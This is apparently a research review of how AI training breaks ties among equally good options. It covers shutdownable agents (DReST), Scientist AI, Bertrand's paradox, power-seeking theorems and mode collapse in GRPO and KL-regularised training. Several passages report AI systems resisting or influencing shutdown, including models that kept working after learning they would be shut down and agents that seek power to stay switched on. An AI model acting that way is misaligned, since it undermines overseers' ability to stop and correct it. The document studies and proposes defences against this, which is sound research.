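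A harder exception arises when resisting and surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful. The agent might then expect 10 paperclips instead of 2 after resisting and surviving, so resisting would be better if shutdown came late. Thornley answers that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, that effort raises its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

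Neutrality also doesn't settle many ordinary decisions, such as whether to invest now for a later return. Suppose the agent can either earn the user $1 now or invest and earn $3 later, if it is still running. Taking the $1 is better if shutdown is early, and investing is better if it is late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up an action's value across the possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. But if a paperclip counts equally in short and long runs, this rule favours resisting shutdown by 10 to 4 in the case where survival is evidence of power. Safety in such cases then depends on Thornley's prediction that the agent will put little effort into resisting.

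### How the reward discourages repetition

Ordinary reinforcement learning always has at least one best policy that never randomises, so it gives an agent no reason to vary the length of its runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward that does. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or *DReST*. The agent plays a series of rounds in the same environment, without being able to tell the rounds apart or remember what it did before. In round i, collecting a coin worth c earns:

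λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m)

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length, so the best short run and the best long run earn the same before the discount.

With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects as much as it can has c/m equal to 1 in each round. In round 2, repeating the first choice gives an exponent of 1 − 1/2 and a reward of 0.949, while switching gives an exponent of 0 − 1/2 and a reward of 1.054.

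| Round | Always short | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 1.054 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

The agent can't alternate, because it doesn't know which round it is in. Like the absent-minded driver, it has to follow the same rule each time, and a random rule does better than either fixed one. Choosing between the two lengths with equal probability in every round earns 4.01 on average. Varying its choice among runs of the same length doesn't increase the reward, because a worse run gets the same discount and collects fewer coins. The best policy therefore always takes the best run of whichever length it chooses.

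Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, in any series of more than one round, every policy with the highest expected return divides its probability evenly among the lengths. This is true of short series but not of all long ones. If the agent picks the short run with probability p, its expected reward in round i of the example is:

0.9^(−(i − 1)/2) · [p(1 − 0.1p)^(i − 1) + (1 − p)(0.9 + 0.1p)^(i − 1)]

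Over 64 rounds, the number used in the experiment, the total reward is about 66.9 for an even split and 67.6 for a 70:30 split. The reward for choosing a neglected length grows at an increasing rate as that length falls behind, so in a long series, choosing one length somewhat less often increases the total. Choosing the same length every time still yields only 18.8.

### The experiments

Thornley and colleagues tested the reward on simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. Entering one square delayed shutdown and gave the agent time to reach a more valuable coin. The researchers measured *neutrality* as the entropy of the agent's choice between the two run lengths, which is at most 1 bit, and *usefulness* as the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose. DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while agents with an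 ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94. So the DReST agents split their choices almost evenly, even though a somewhat uneven split would have earned about 1% more.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. Their DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality on these new grids, compared with 0 for agents trained in the standard way, and were 11% or 18% more useful, depending on the training algorithm. The standard agents did better on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that randomness kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

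They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written scenarios. In one, the model has to write a policy memo, which can score 7 or 6 out of 10 with the default running time and 10 or 8 with extra time. The model picks one of the four results, and DReST rewards it for varying between the 7 and the 10 while avoiding the 6 and the 8.

The more important test used 500 scenarios in which the model could change the odds of an early or late shutdown by accepting lower scores. In one, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would give a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, which would give a score of 9. It can change the odds to 30% and 70%, but the effort lowers the scores to 3 and 8. Changing the odds raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late. A model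 that maximises its expected score should therefore change the odds, and a neutral one should not.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between lengths (bits) | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of scenarios where influencing shutdown is the likelier choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

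The models had trained only on choices between outcomes that were certain, so this is evidence that the training carries over in the direction Thornley predicted. But a neutral model would never give up something to influence shutdown, and Qwen's sampled answers still do so about 30% of the time. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could gain running time by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

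Cullen and colleagues also ran three control tests of 200 scenarios each. Influencing shutdown improved the score for both lengths in one test, had no effect on the score for either length in another, and lowered both the expected score and the score for each length in the last. Qwen behaved roughly as a neutral agent should, favouring influence when it improved the score, becoming nearly indifferent when it had no effect, and weakly avoiding it when it lowered the score. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so had no effect on the score or improved it. It seems to have learned a rule closer to "leave the shutdown time alone" than to neutrality. This rule differs from the one in Thornley's argument and, though it may sound safer, could make an agent less useful.

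### A lack of preference or a habit

Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term for behaviour, so by his definition an agent that chooses at random lacks a preference, whatever is going on inside it. The practical question is whether such an agent will also do the other thing he wants, and refuse to give anything up to influence which option it gets.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad for language models, because they give every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with an average probability of 0.995, yet the definition would count it as having no preference. A developer therefore needs a threshold for how random the choices must be, such as a minimum entropy.

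The experiments show more than random choice. In the memo scenario, a DReST model should split evenly between a short run worth 7 and a long run worth 10, yet always choose a long run worth 10 over a long run worth 8. The trained models did this almost perfectly on new tasks. An agent that regarded the two lengths as exactly equal would have changed its choice when the scores changed, so the models seem unable to rank the two options rather than indifferent between them.

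But the same behaviour could come from a preference for even odds. The man who wants eggs on 60% of mornings also varies his choices, and he might well pay to keep his preferred mixture. DReST rewards a mixture directly, so an agent could learn to value it. The speech scenario would not reveal a preference for even odds, because paying moves the odds further from even, from 60:40 to 30:70. A better test would start with a 90% chance of early shutdown and let the agent pay to make it 50%. A neutral agent would refuse, while one that preferred even odds might accept.

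Thornley's argument does not require an exactly even split. Thornley and colleagues say that an agent that chooses at random and then pays to change the odds is like a person who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. Paying to bias the coin is self-defeating even if it was biased from the start, because the person could have picked an option without tossing it. In a further test on grids, they made one length up to ten times as rewarding as the other and removed the correction for this. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 bits, which means the agents still chose the less likely length at least 11% of the time.

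With many possible lengths, an exactly even split could be undesirable, since it may favour survival if most of those lengths are long.

### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that POST makes agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. The tax dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does the best it can in a run of each length but ignores that it could do more by choosing a longer run.

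In Thorstad's example, an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that extends its run from two steps to five. A DReST agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. If the short run were worth 1 coin and the long run 100, the agent would collect 50.5 on average instead of 100. With ten possible lengths and almost all the value in one of them, an even split would lose about 90% of that value. The usefulness scores in the experiments don't reflect this loss, because they compare each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense.

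Thornley's reply to the windscreen example explains why the agent's choice is consistent with its own preferences, but the user may still care a lot about how long the agent runs. His better answer to Thorstad is that deployed agents are uncertain how long they will run, and so would not choose between lengths at random. Even then, the agent would be less useful in some situations. For example, a delivery robot with a low battery would not spend time recharging merely to keep itself running. A developer could train it to value following an instruction to recharge, but would then be relying on some of the complicated human preferences that Thornley hoped to avoid.

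Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for resistance is weak. He discusses an experiment in which three of thirteen models kept working 88% to 95% of the time after learning that the next step would shut them down. A simple instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The agents in these experiments were doing harmless tasks, so the results are weak evidence either way about a capable agent with harmful goals, the case Thornley has in mind.

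*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving the agent a preference about shutdown instead of removing one. Obeying an instruction to shut down would take priority over any amount of success at other tasks. The agent could still value running longer until someone told it to stop. But it would have to learn this priority correctly, and Thornley's proposal is meant for when training fails to make an agent reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

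### Random choice wherever people are indifferent

A 2025 forum proposal called "calibrating indifference" extends the idea beyond shutdown by training models to choose at random wherever people are indifferent. If people were indifferent between restaurants A to D, a chatbot would spread its suggestions over all four, and consistently favoring A would be a noticeable sign of a preference that nobody had asked for.

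The difficulty is finding out where people are indifferent. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare may also choose at random, and so may reverse her choice when asked again. A group that splits evenly between two answers may contain nobody who is indifferent. The proposal would also give up the advantages of a fixed rule, such as coordination, in many harmless cases. And it would not guarantee that a model had no hidden leanings, because output that looks random can still carry a model's traits.

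### Scientist AI and predictions without a stake in the outcome

LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes to avoid unwanted preferences by building a system that predicts instead of acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for the predictor at the centre of this design, *Scientist AI*. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from updating a fixed prior on a fixed set of data. The training objective measures how far the predictor is from this posterior so, like the KL-regularised objective, it has one best solution.

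Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. This rules out the usual practice of rewarding answers for their effects on users. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, such as releasing its own answer. A separate guardrail uses these forecasts to withhold an answer when the estimated risk of harm is too high.

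Real training never reaches the target exactly, and many imperfect predictors may miss it by the same amount. The safety argument is about these ties. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their score on the training objective and ask how many in each group would be dangerous. They prove that, under their assumptions, training has a small probability of producing a predictor that would cause more than a set level of harm even with the guardrail in place.

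The proof's two main assumptions are that dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar scores and that training does not steer toward them. The argument for the first is that a predictor would have to underestimate serious harm in a coordinated way across many questions in order to cause it. Consequence invariance makes the second plausible. Christiano objected to Taylor's entropy proposal because flawed plans might outnumber sound ones among those with the top score. Bengio and colleagues assume the opposite about predictors, and their argument is much weaker if they are wrong.

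The argument also requires a way to label the data that distinguishes "someone claimed this" from "this is true". Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but do not provide a finished method. Their argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, so it does not help if the data contain too little evidence of a danger.

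Another kind of tie arises when a prediction affects what it predicts. Suppose that if a predictor announced a 90% chance of restaurant A filling up tonight, people would rush to book, and the chance would then be 90%. If it announced a 20% chance, there would be no rush, and the chance would be 20%. Either forecast would be accurate if announced, so accuracy alone cannot decide between them. A predictor that picked the forecast whose result it preferred would be acting as an agent.

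A disinterested predictor would have to break such ties without regard to the consequences. For instance, it could release the most uncertain forecast. If we measure uncertainty by entropy, as Jaynes did, that is the 20% forecast, which has 0.72 bits compared with 0.47 for the other.

The safety bound limits the danger from predictors that depart from the posterior. It assumes that the posterior already gives one answer, so it can't determine which of these forecasts is right. The guardrail offers some protection because it can withhold a forecast whose release looks harmful. When both forecasts are harmless, a fixed rule can select one without being designed to bring about a particular result, but the choice still affects people. In this example, always releasing the less committal forecast would keep restaurant A from having a full house.

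## What counts as one action

To spread probability evenly, a designer first has to decide what counts as one action. The dinner example has so far counted each restaurant once, but a language model produces text, and it can recommend the same restaurant in many ways. Suppose there are 90 acceptable wordings that recommend A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. Suppose also that A, B and C are Italian and D is Thai. Choosing "evenly" could then mean any of these policies:

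| What the policy counts | A (Italian) | B (Italian) | C (Italian) | D (Thai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Restaurants | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cuisines | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

All three policies earn the full reward, and each has the highest possible entropy over the options it makes equally likely. The policy that is even over wordings has 6.64 bits of entropy over the 100 wordings but only 0.60 bits over the four restaurants, about half the entropy of the base proportions with E removed. A policy can be even over both restaurants and cuisines only if every cuisine has the same number of restaurants.

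One argument for maximum entropy depends in the same way on what counts as one action. Jaynes showed in 1968 that the maximum-entropy distribution matches the frequencies that can occur in the most ways. If four users each ask for a restaurant and there are four to choose from, they can get four different ones in 24 ways and all get A in one way. But if we count each wording separately, with 90 for A and 6, 3 and 1 for the others, they can get four different restaurants in 38,880 ways (24 × 90 × 6 × 3 × 1) and all get A in about 65.6 million ways (90⁴).

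### Bertrand's paradox

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem of this kind in 1889. The corners of an equilateral triangle lie on a circle. A *chord* is a straight line joining two points on the circle. What is the probability that a chord chosen at random is longer than a side of the triangle?

Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. There are at least three ways to choose a chord "at random":

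- Choose the distance of its midpoint from the centre, with every distance up to the radius equally likely. Half of these distances are short enough, so the probability is 1/2.
- Put one end at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end evenly around the circle. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the opposite arc, so the probability is 1/3.
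- Choose the midpoint evenly over the area inside the circle. The region within half a radius of the centre has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method applies the principle of indifference, one to distances, one to endpoints and one to midpoints. The same difficulty arises with the restaurants, even though the list is finite, because the result depends on how one groups the options.

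### The red bus and the blue bus

In choice theory, Luce proposed in 1959 that a person chooses each option with a probability equal to its value divided by the total value of all the options. Softmax is the case where an option's value is exp(R/τ), and an even spread is the case where all the values are equal.

Suppose a traveller is equally likely to go to work by car or by blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. If all three options have the same value, Luce's rule gives each a probability of 1/3, so adding the red bus makes the traveller drive less often. It is more plausible that the car would keep its probability of 1/2 and each bus would get 1/4.

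Blavatskyy (2023) attributes the example to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 criticism of Luce. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models* credit the bus example to another economist, Daniel McFadden, and a related example to Debreu. In Debreu's example, a person choosing between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris is equally likely to take either, and the same is true if the Paris trip comes with an extra dollar. But she always takes Paris with the dollar over Paris alone. Under Luce's rule, both Paris trips would have the same value as Rome, so she would choose each Paris trip equally often when offered the two.

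The error comes from *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is available. In the plausible version of the bus story, adding the red bus changes the ratio of car to blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

Keeping the proportions of a reference distribution also obeys this principle, so it has a similar problem when an option disappears. If the probabilities are 0.50 for the car and 0.25 for each bus, and the blue bus stops running, keeping the proportions raises the car's probability to 2/3. But most people who took the blue bus would take the red one. Similarly, removing restaurant E from the base model's list gives 0.07 of E's 0.10 to A and only 0.002 to D. If E's customers went there for Thai food, most of its share should go to D.

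*On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice behaviour* explains that some models of choice avoid the problem by grouping similar options in a tree. The traveller first chooses between car and bus, then between buses. The policy that is even over cuisines works this way, but someone has to choose the tree. If the first branch separated nearby restaurants from distant ones, and only A was nearby, A would get a probability of 0.50 and D 0.17.

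### Counting by meaning

One reply is to group texts that mean the same thing and spread probability evenly over the groups. This deals well with the 100 wordings, since most people would agree that "Try A" and "I suggest A" are the same recommendation. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, also treats texts with the same meaning as one answer.

Sorting texts by meaning, with each text in exactly one group, assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive. Similarity in meaning often isn't transitive. "Eat at A" is close to "Eat at the bar at A", which is close to "Have a drink at the bar at A", but the first text recommends dinner and the last may not. What counts as the same also depends on the user's purpose. Two branches of a restaurant chain are different suggestions for someone in a hurry but the same for someone who is tired of the menu.

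The purpose of spreading choices can sometimes determine what counts as one action. Lochab and colleagues prove that when options can be lost, an even spread keeps the most probability in the worst case, so the useful unit to count is whatever can fail on its own. If restaurants close one at a time, spreading evenly over restaurants keeps at least 0.75 of the probability, while spreading evenly over cuisines may keep only 0.50. If a supplier's problem can close every restaurant of one cuisine, spreading evenly over cuisines is safer, because it guarantees 0.50 rather than 0.25.

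### Using the symmetries of the problem

Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that Bertrand's question has a definite answer. He agreed that intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally likely, and proposed applying indifference to whole problems instead. Bertrand did not specify the size or position of the circle, so if the question has an answer, it can't depend on either.

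Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Let G(a) be the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a fraction *a* of the radius from the centre. A straw crosses a smaller circle with the same centre, *a* times as wide, exactly when its midpoint lies inside that circle. If size doesn't matter, the straws that cross the smaller circle must follow the same distribution within it, so:

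G(ab) = G(a) · G(b)

The continuous solutions have the form G(a) = a^q, where q is a positive constant, so the probability that a chord is longer than a side is (1/2)^q. Choosing distances evenly corresponds to q = 1, and choosing midpoints evenly over the area corresponds to q = 2. Choosing endpoints evenly fails the test. With that method, the chord passes within half the radius of the center with probability 1/3. The probability for a quarter of the radius would then have to be 1/9, but it is about 0.16.

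Jaynes then required the answer to stay the same if the circle moved slightly, which leaves only q = 1 and a probability of 1/2. He and Charles Tyler tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers. The effect of moving the circle depends on how one selects the chord. Moving the circle under a fallen straw changes the chord's midpoint. But if someone throws a dart and draws the chord with its midpoint where the dart landed, moving the circle does not move that point, and the answer is 1/4. Drory concludes that Jaynes's experiment did not confirm an independent argument, because the argument already described tossing straws mathematically.

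Symmetry works best when we know the process. In Jaynes's example of a poker hand, the problem does not specify the order of the cards before shuffling, so the answer must be the same for every order. With the restaurants, it is less clear which changes leave the problem the same. If cuisine matters, we can swap A, B and C with one another but not with D. Symmetry then requires equal probabilities for A, B and C but allows D any probability from 0 to 1.

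Other problems seem to have too many symmetries. Suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? If every share of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/3. Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to this problem unambiguously.

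### Adopting a reference measure

For continuous quantities, such as lengths, there is no list of options to count. The usual entropy formula then gives a different result if one changes the units, or replaces a length by its square. Jaynes's own remedy was to start with a finite set of points and let them become denser. This leads to a formula that compares the probability density p with a *reference measure* m, which describes how densely the points lie:

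H = −∫ p(x) · log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

Changing the units multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If m adds up to 1, the formula is minus the KL divergence of p from m, so with no further information the best choice of p is m.

The same idea works for a list if we replace entropy with −Σ π(a) · log [π(a)/m(a)]. If we split A into its 90 wordings, and π and m both divide A's probability among them in the same proportions, the total does not change. The result no longer depends on how finely we divide the options, but someone has to supply m. If m is even over restaurants, we get back the policy that counts restaurants.

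A base model is a natural candidate for m. If the only requirement is never to name E, maximising the new formula gives the base proportions with E removed, 70:20:8:2. The base model's probability for A is the sum of its probabilities for all the texts that recommend A, so A gets 0.70 whether we count wordings or restaurants. This is an advantage over an even spread. Using a base model also moves the reply towards the view that a system should keep a trusted distribution's proportions, and it assumes that the base model's probabilities deserve that trust.

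### Counting choices over time

The count matters more when an agent makes several choices in a row. In soft reinforcement learning, eight equally good continuations add τ · log 8 to a state's value, or 0.208 at τ = 0.1, whether they are eight careers or eight ways of holding a cup.

These bonuses add up over time. Suppose an agent can either finish a task now for a reward of 1 or take five steps that earn no reward, choosing among eight useless actions at each step. Without discounting, the five steps earn 1.04 in entropy bonuses, so the soft policy chooses them over finishing the task about 60% of the time.

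A related problem arises when several sequences of actions lead to the same result. Suppose an agent can either arrange an evening out by booking a table, calling a taxi and inviting a friend, in any order, or have food delivered. If both results are worth 1, the soft policy treats the six possible orders as separate plans and arranges the evening out 6/7 of the time. Ten tasks that could be done in any order would give more than 3.6 million plans with the same result.

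This matters to researchers who work on *generative flow networks* (GFlowNets), which build objects step by step and are trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead produces each object with probability proportional to its reward multiplied by the number of paths that lead to it. Objects that take more steps to build usually have exponentially more paths, so they appear far too often.

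*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) describes a correction that adjusts the reward at each step, using a probability for each state the agent could have come from. In the dinner example, this can amount to subtracting τ · log 6 from the reward for each of the six orders. The six orders together then have the same weight as the single delivery plan, so the agent chooses each result half the time.

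*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no correction is necessary when every result has only one path. This is true of a language model that writes from left to right, because only one path leads to each sequence of tokens. But many sequences can recommend the same restaurant in different words. Correcting for paths does not account for this, so the designer still has to decide which final results count as the same.

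### Staying switched on

Spreading its choices evenly over results can also make an agent avoid shutdown, even if its reward gives it no reason to. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown, because an agent that is still running can reach more outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli extend this to many other ways of making decisions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They imagine a simple version of Pac-Man that ends with death, a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways, and surviving is best in four of them. More generally, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, reassigning the utilities favours the larger set at least n times as often as the smaller one. They prove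 this for agents that choose evenly among the best outcomes, as well as for strict maximisers and softmax choosers.

When outcomes tie exactly, we don't need to consider other reward functions. Suppose ten outcomes share the top score, and nine of them require the agent to stay switched on. An agent that chooses evenly among the ten will stay on 90% of the time.

This figure also depends on how the options are counted. If the agent chose evenly between its immediate actions, "shut down" and "continue", it would stay on only 50% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to turning a steering wheel at random rather than driving to a random destination. If an engineer distinguished 81 ways of shutting down, say by the exact time and the final log entry, but still counted nine ways of staying on, an agent choosing evenly among all 90 would stay on only 10% of the time.

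The result shows a risk in how ties are broken, which designers can avoid in several ways. They can use a fixed rule that favours the outcome in which the agent shuts down, a reference distribution that gives that outcome whatever probability they trust, or a reward for accepting shutdown, which breaks the tie. For a soft policy at τ = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.22 for shutting down makes the odds even, and an extra reward of 1 reduces the chance of staying on to about 0.04%.

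### Strategies and texts in uniform-correct training

The same ambiguity affects the training method of Lochab and colleagues, which aims to make a model choose evenly among correct answers. When they explain why training reduces variety, they define a "solution" as a cluster of answers that use the same reasoning strategy. But when they estimate the training update, they weight each sampled text based on the inverse of its own probability, so rarer texts count for more.

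Making a policy more even over texts can make it less even over strategies. Suppose a common strategy has 90 possible wordings, each with a probability of 0.01, and a rare strategy has a single wording with a probability of 0.10. A typical sample of ten answers might contain nine different texts that use the common strategy and one that uses the rare strategy. Ordinary training gives each of the ten the same weight, so the rare strategy gets 10%. Full inverse weighting gives each common-strategy text a weight of 100 and the rare-strategy text a weight of 10, so the rare strategy's share falls to 10/910, or about 1%. That share is correct for a policy that is even over the 91 texts, but it makes the rare strategy rarer.

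Length adds a further bias. Including 100 extra tokens that each have a probability of 0.8 makes a solution about five billion times less probable, so the formula, taken literally, would enormously favour long-winded solutions.

In their experiments, Lochab and colleagues measured variety differently, as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that did not appear in the other correct answers. Their method increased this share, so the models' answers became more varied in at least this respect. But two answers can contain different equations and still use the same strategy, so a direct test of variety in strategy would have to group the answers by strategy before and after training.

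### What would settle the count

A policy can't be even over wordings, restaurants and cuisines all at once when the groups have different sizes. It is more realistic to hope that each purpose has one natural way of counting. Researchers could test this by giving several mathematicians the same 100 correct proofs and asking each to group them by strategy independently. If the mathematicians largely agreed, and their groups stayed the same when another 100 proofs were added, there would be a good case for counting by strategy in mathematics.

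The groups should also help us predict what happens when circumstances change. If a theorem that many of the proofs rely on turned out to be false, proofs in the same group should usually fail together. A policy based on the groups should also pass a version of the bus test, in which adding paraphrases of one proof doesn't change the probability that the policy chooses that proof's strategy.

Proofs may pass these tests while restaurants or stories fail them. People might group restaurants by cuisine, price or distance, depending on what they wanted that evening. Asking the user what kind of variety she wants would then be more useful than looking for a neutral way to count the options.

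## What training does with ties, and what evenness costs

Training divides a model's probability among equally good answers even if developers never decide what the division should be. Often one answer ends up with nearly all the probability, a result known as *mode collapse*. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about the cause, which matters because some remedies aim for an even spread and others only try to stop the collapse.

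### How a small lead grows

Lochab and colleagues trace the collapse to sampling. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO draws K answers to a prompt, marks each right or wrong, and computes each answer's *advantage*. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every correct answer in a group has the same advantage, A⁺, so an answer that appears five times gets five times as much reinforcement as an equally correct answer that appears once.

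For two correct answers y₁ and y₂, the expected change in the logarithm of π(y₁)/π(y₂) after one update is:

η · A⁺ · K · [π(y₁) − π(y₂)]

Here η is the learning rate. If y₁ is ahead, its lead grows on average, and a larger lead grows faster. In groups of eight answers from the base model, restaurant A appears about five times per group, while D is missing from 86% of groups (0.982⁸). A missing answer gets no reinforcement and loses probability as the others gain. An answer whose probability is far below 1/K rarely recovers.

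Lochab and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it along with another of the same colour. The urn explains why early luck has lasting effects, but the problem is worse under GRPO because the leading answer's share tends to rise, unlike the leading colour's share in the urn. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the share of red settles at a random value, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

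They tested the mechanism in a small setting with 20 possible outputs, 3 of them correct, where they could track every probability over 300 updates. When the correct outputs' probabilities started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs, and the entropy among correct outputs fell to 16% of its maximum. The same happened with a starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, though entropy fell only to 32%. When all three started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but chance determined which: the first did so three times and the other two once each. An even policy is therefore unstable under this kind of training, and a strong preference in the finished model may mean only that one answer came up slightly more often in the first few groups.

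Group size affects how often rare answers miss out. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that an update changes the model without including a particular rare answer. If correct answers have a total probability of μ and the rare one has a probability of ρ, the chance is:

(1 − ρ)^K − (μ − ρ)^K − (1 − μ)^K

The first term is the chance that the rare answer is missing. The other two terms remove groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong, because every advantage in those groups is zero and GRPO changes nothing. For restaurant D, the chance that a group causes an update but leaves D out is 18% with groups of 2, 50% with 8, 61% with 16, 54% with 32 and 10% with 128. Medium-sized groups are worst for D because they usually cause an update but often don't include D.

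Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models. Training with groups of 8 answers instead of 2 improved accuracy on the first attempt but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Their remedy shrinks the updates from groups in which most answers are correct. With groups of 8, it raised the average share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, without reducing first-attempt accuracy.

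### A target that is already uneven

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find a second cause of uneven choices in the training objective. With a KL penalty, even perfect training would leave the open restaurants at 70:20:8:2, because equal rewards preserve the base model's proportions. If the base model is a million times more likely to give one of two equally rewarded answers than the other, so is the best policy.

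A small difference in reward can make one answer far more likely than another. Suppose the base model gives two answers the same probability and one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, that answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

Adjusting β seldom makes actions equally likely. Suppose D's reward were 1.1 and A's were 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy would choose A 13 times as often as D, because the base model's bias towards A would outweigh D's higher reward. At β = 0.01, the reward difference would outweigh that bias, and the policy would choose D 629 times as often as A. The two would be equally likely only at a β of about 0.028.

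*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes a seemingly opposite claim, that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, but its proof shows only that every action keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. D's 2% meets the first standard, as would one chance in a billion, but it arguably doesn't meet the second.

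Their correction, *mode-anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), adds just enough reward to cancel the base model's bias. It picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest reference probability, and gives every good answer *y* the reward:

R(z) + β · log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the KL-regularised formula cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers become equally likely. In the dinner example, A is the anchor and is 35 times as likely as D under the base model, so D must get an extra reward of β · ln 35.

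| Restaurant | Base probability | Extra reward at β = 0.1 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.018 | 0.356 | 0.25 |
| E (closed) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.000002 |

In practice, MARA uses only the answers in the current batch, so nobody has to list all the good ones in advance. But the bonus depends on the probability of the whole text, so it rewards unusual wordings as well as unusual restaurants. It also magnifies mistakes in the reward, since a rare bad reply that the checker wrongly accepts gets one of the largest bonuses.

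GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a small language model to answer "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model preferred. Many of the MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often. The ordinary runs seem to have moved further toward a single answer than the KL target requires. Unless the base model already gave one answer almost exclusively, sampling probably contributed to this shift.

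The other results were more modest. On creative requests to a chatbot, a standard method produced an average of 3.88 distinct kinds of answer and the better version of MARA produced 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. That version also scored higher on a separate reward model, 1.60 against 1.28. Diversity measured by sentence meaning hardly changed and was below the untrained model's. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA raised the number of good molecules found from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another.

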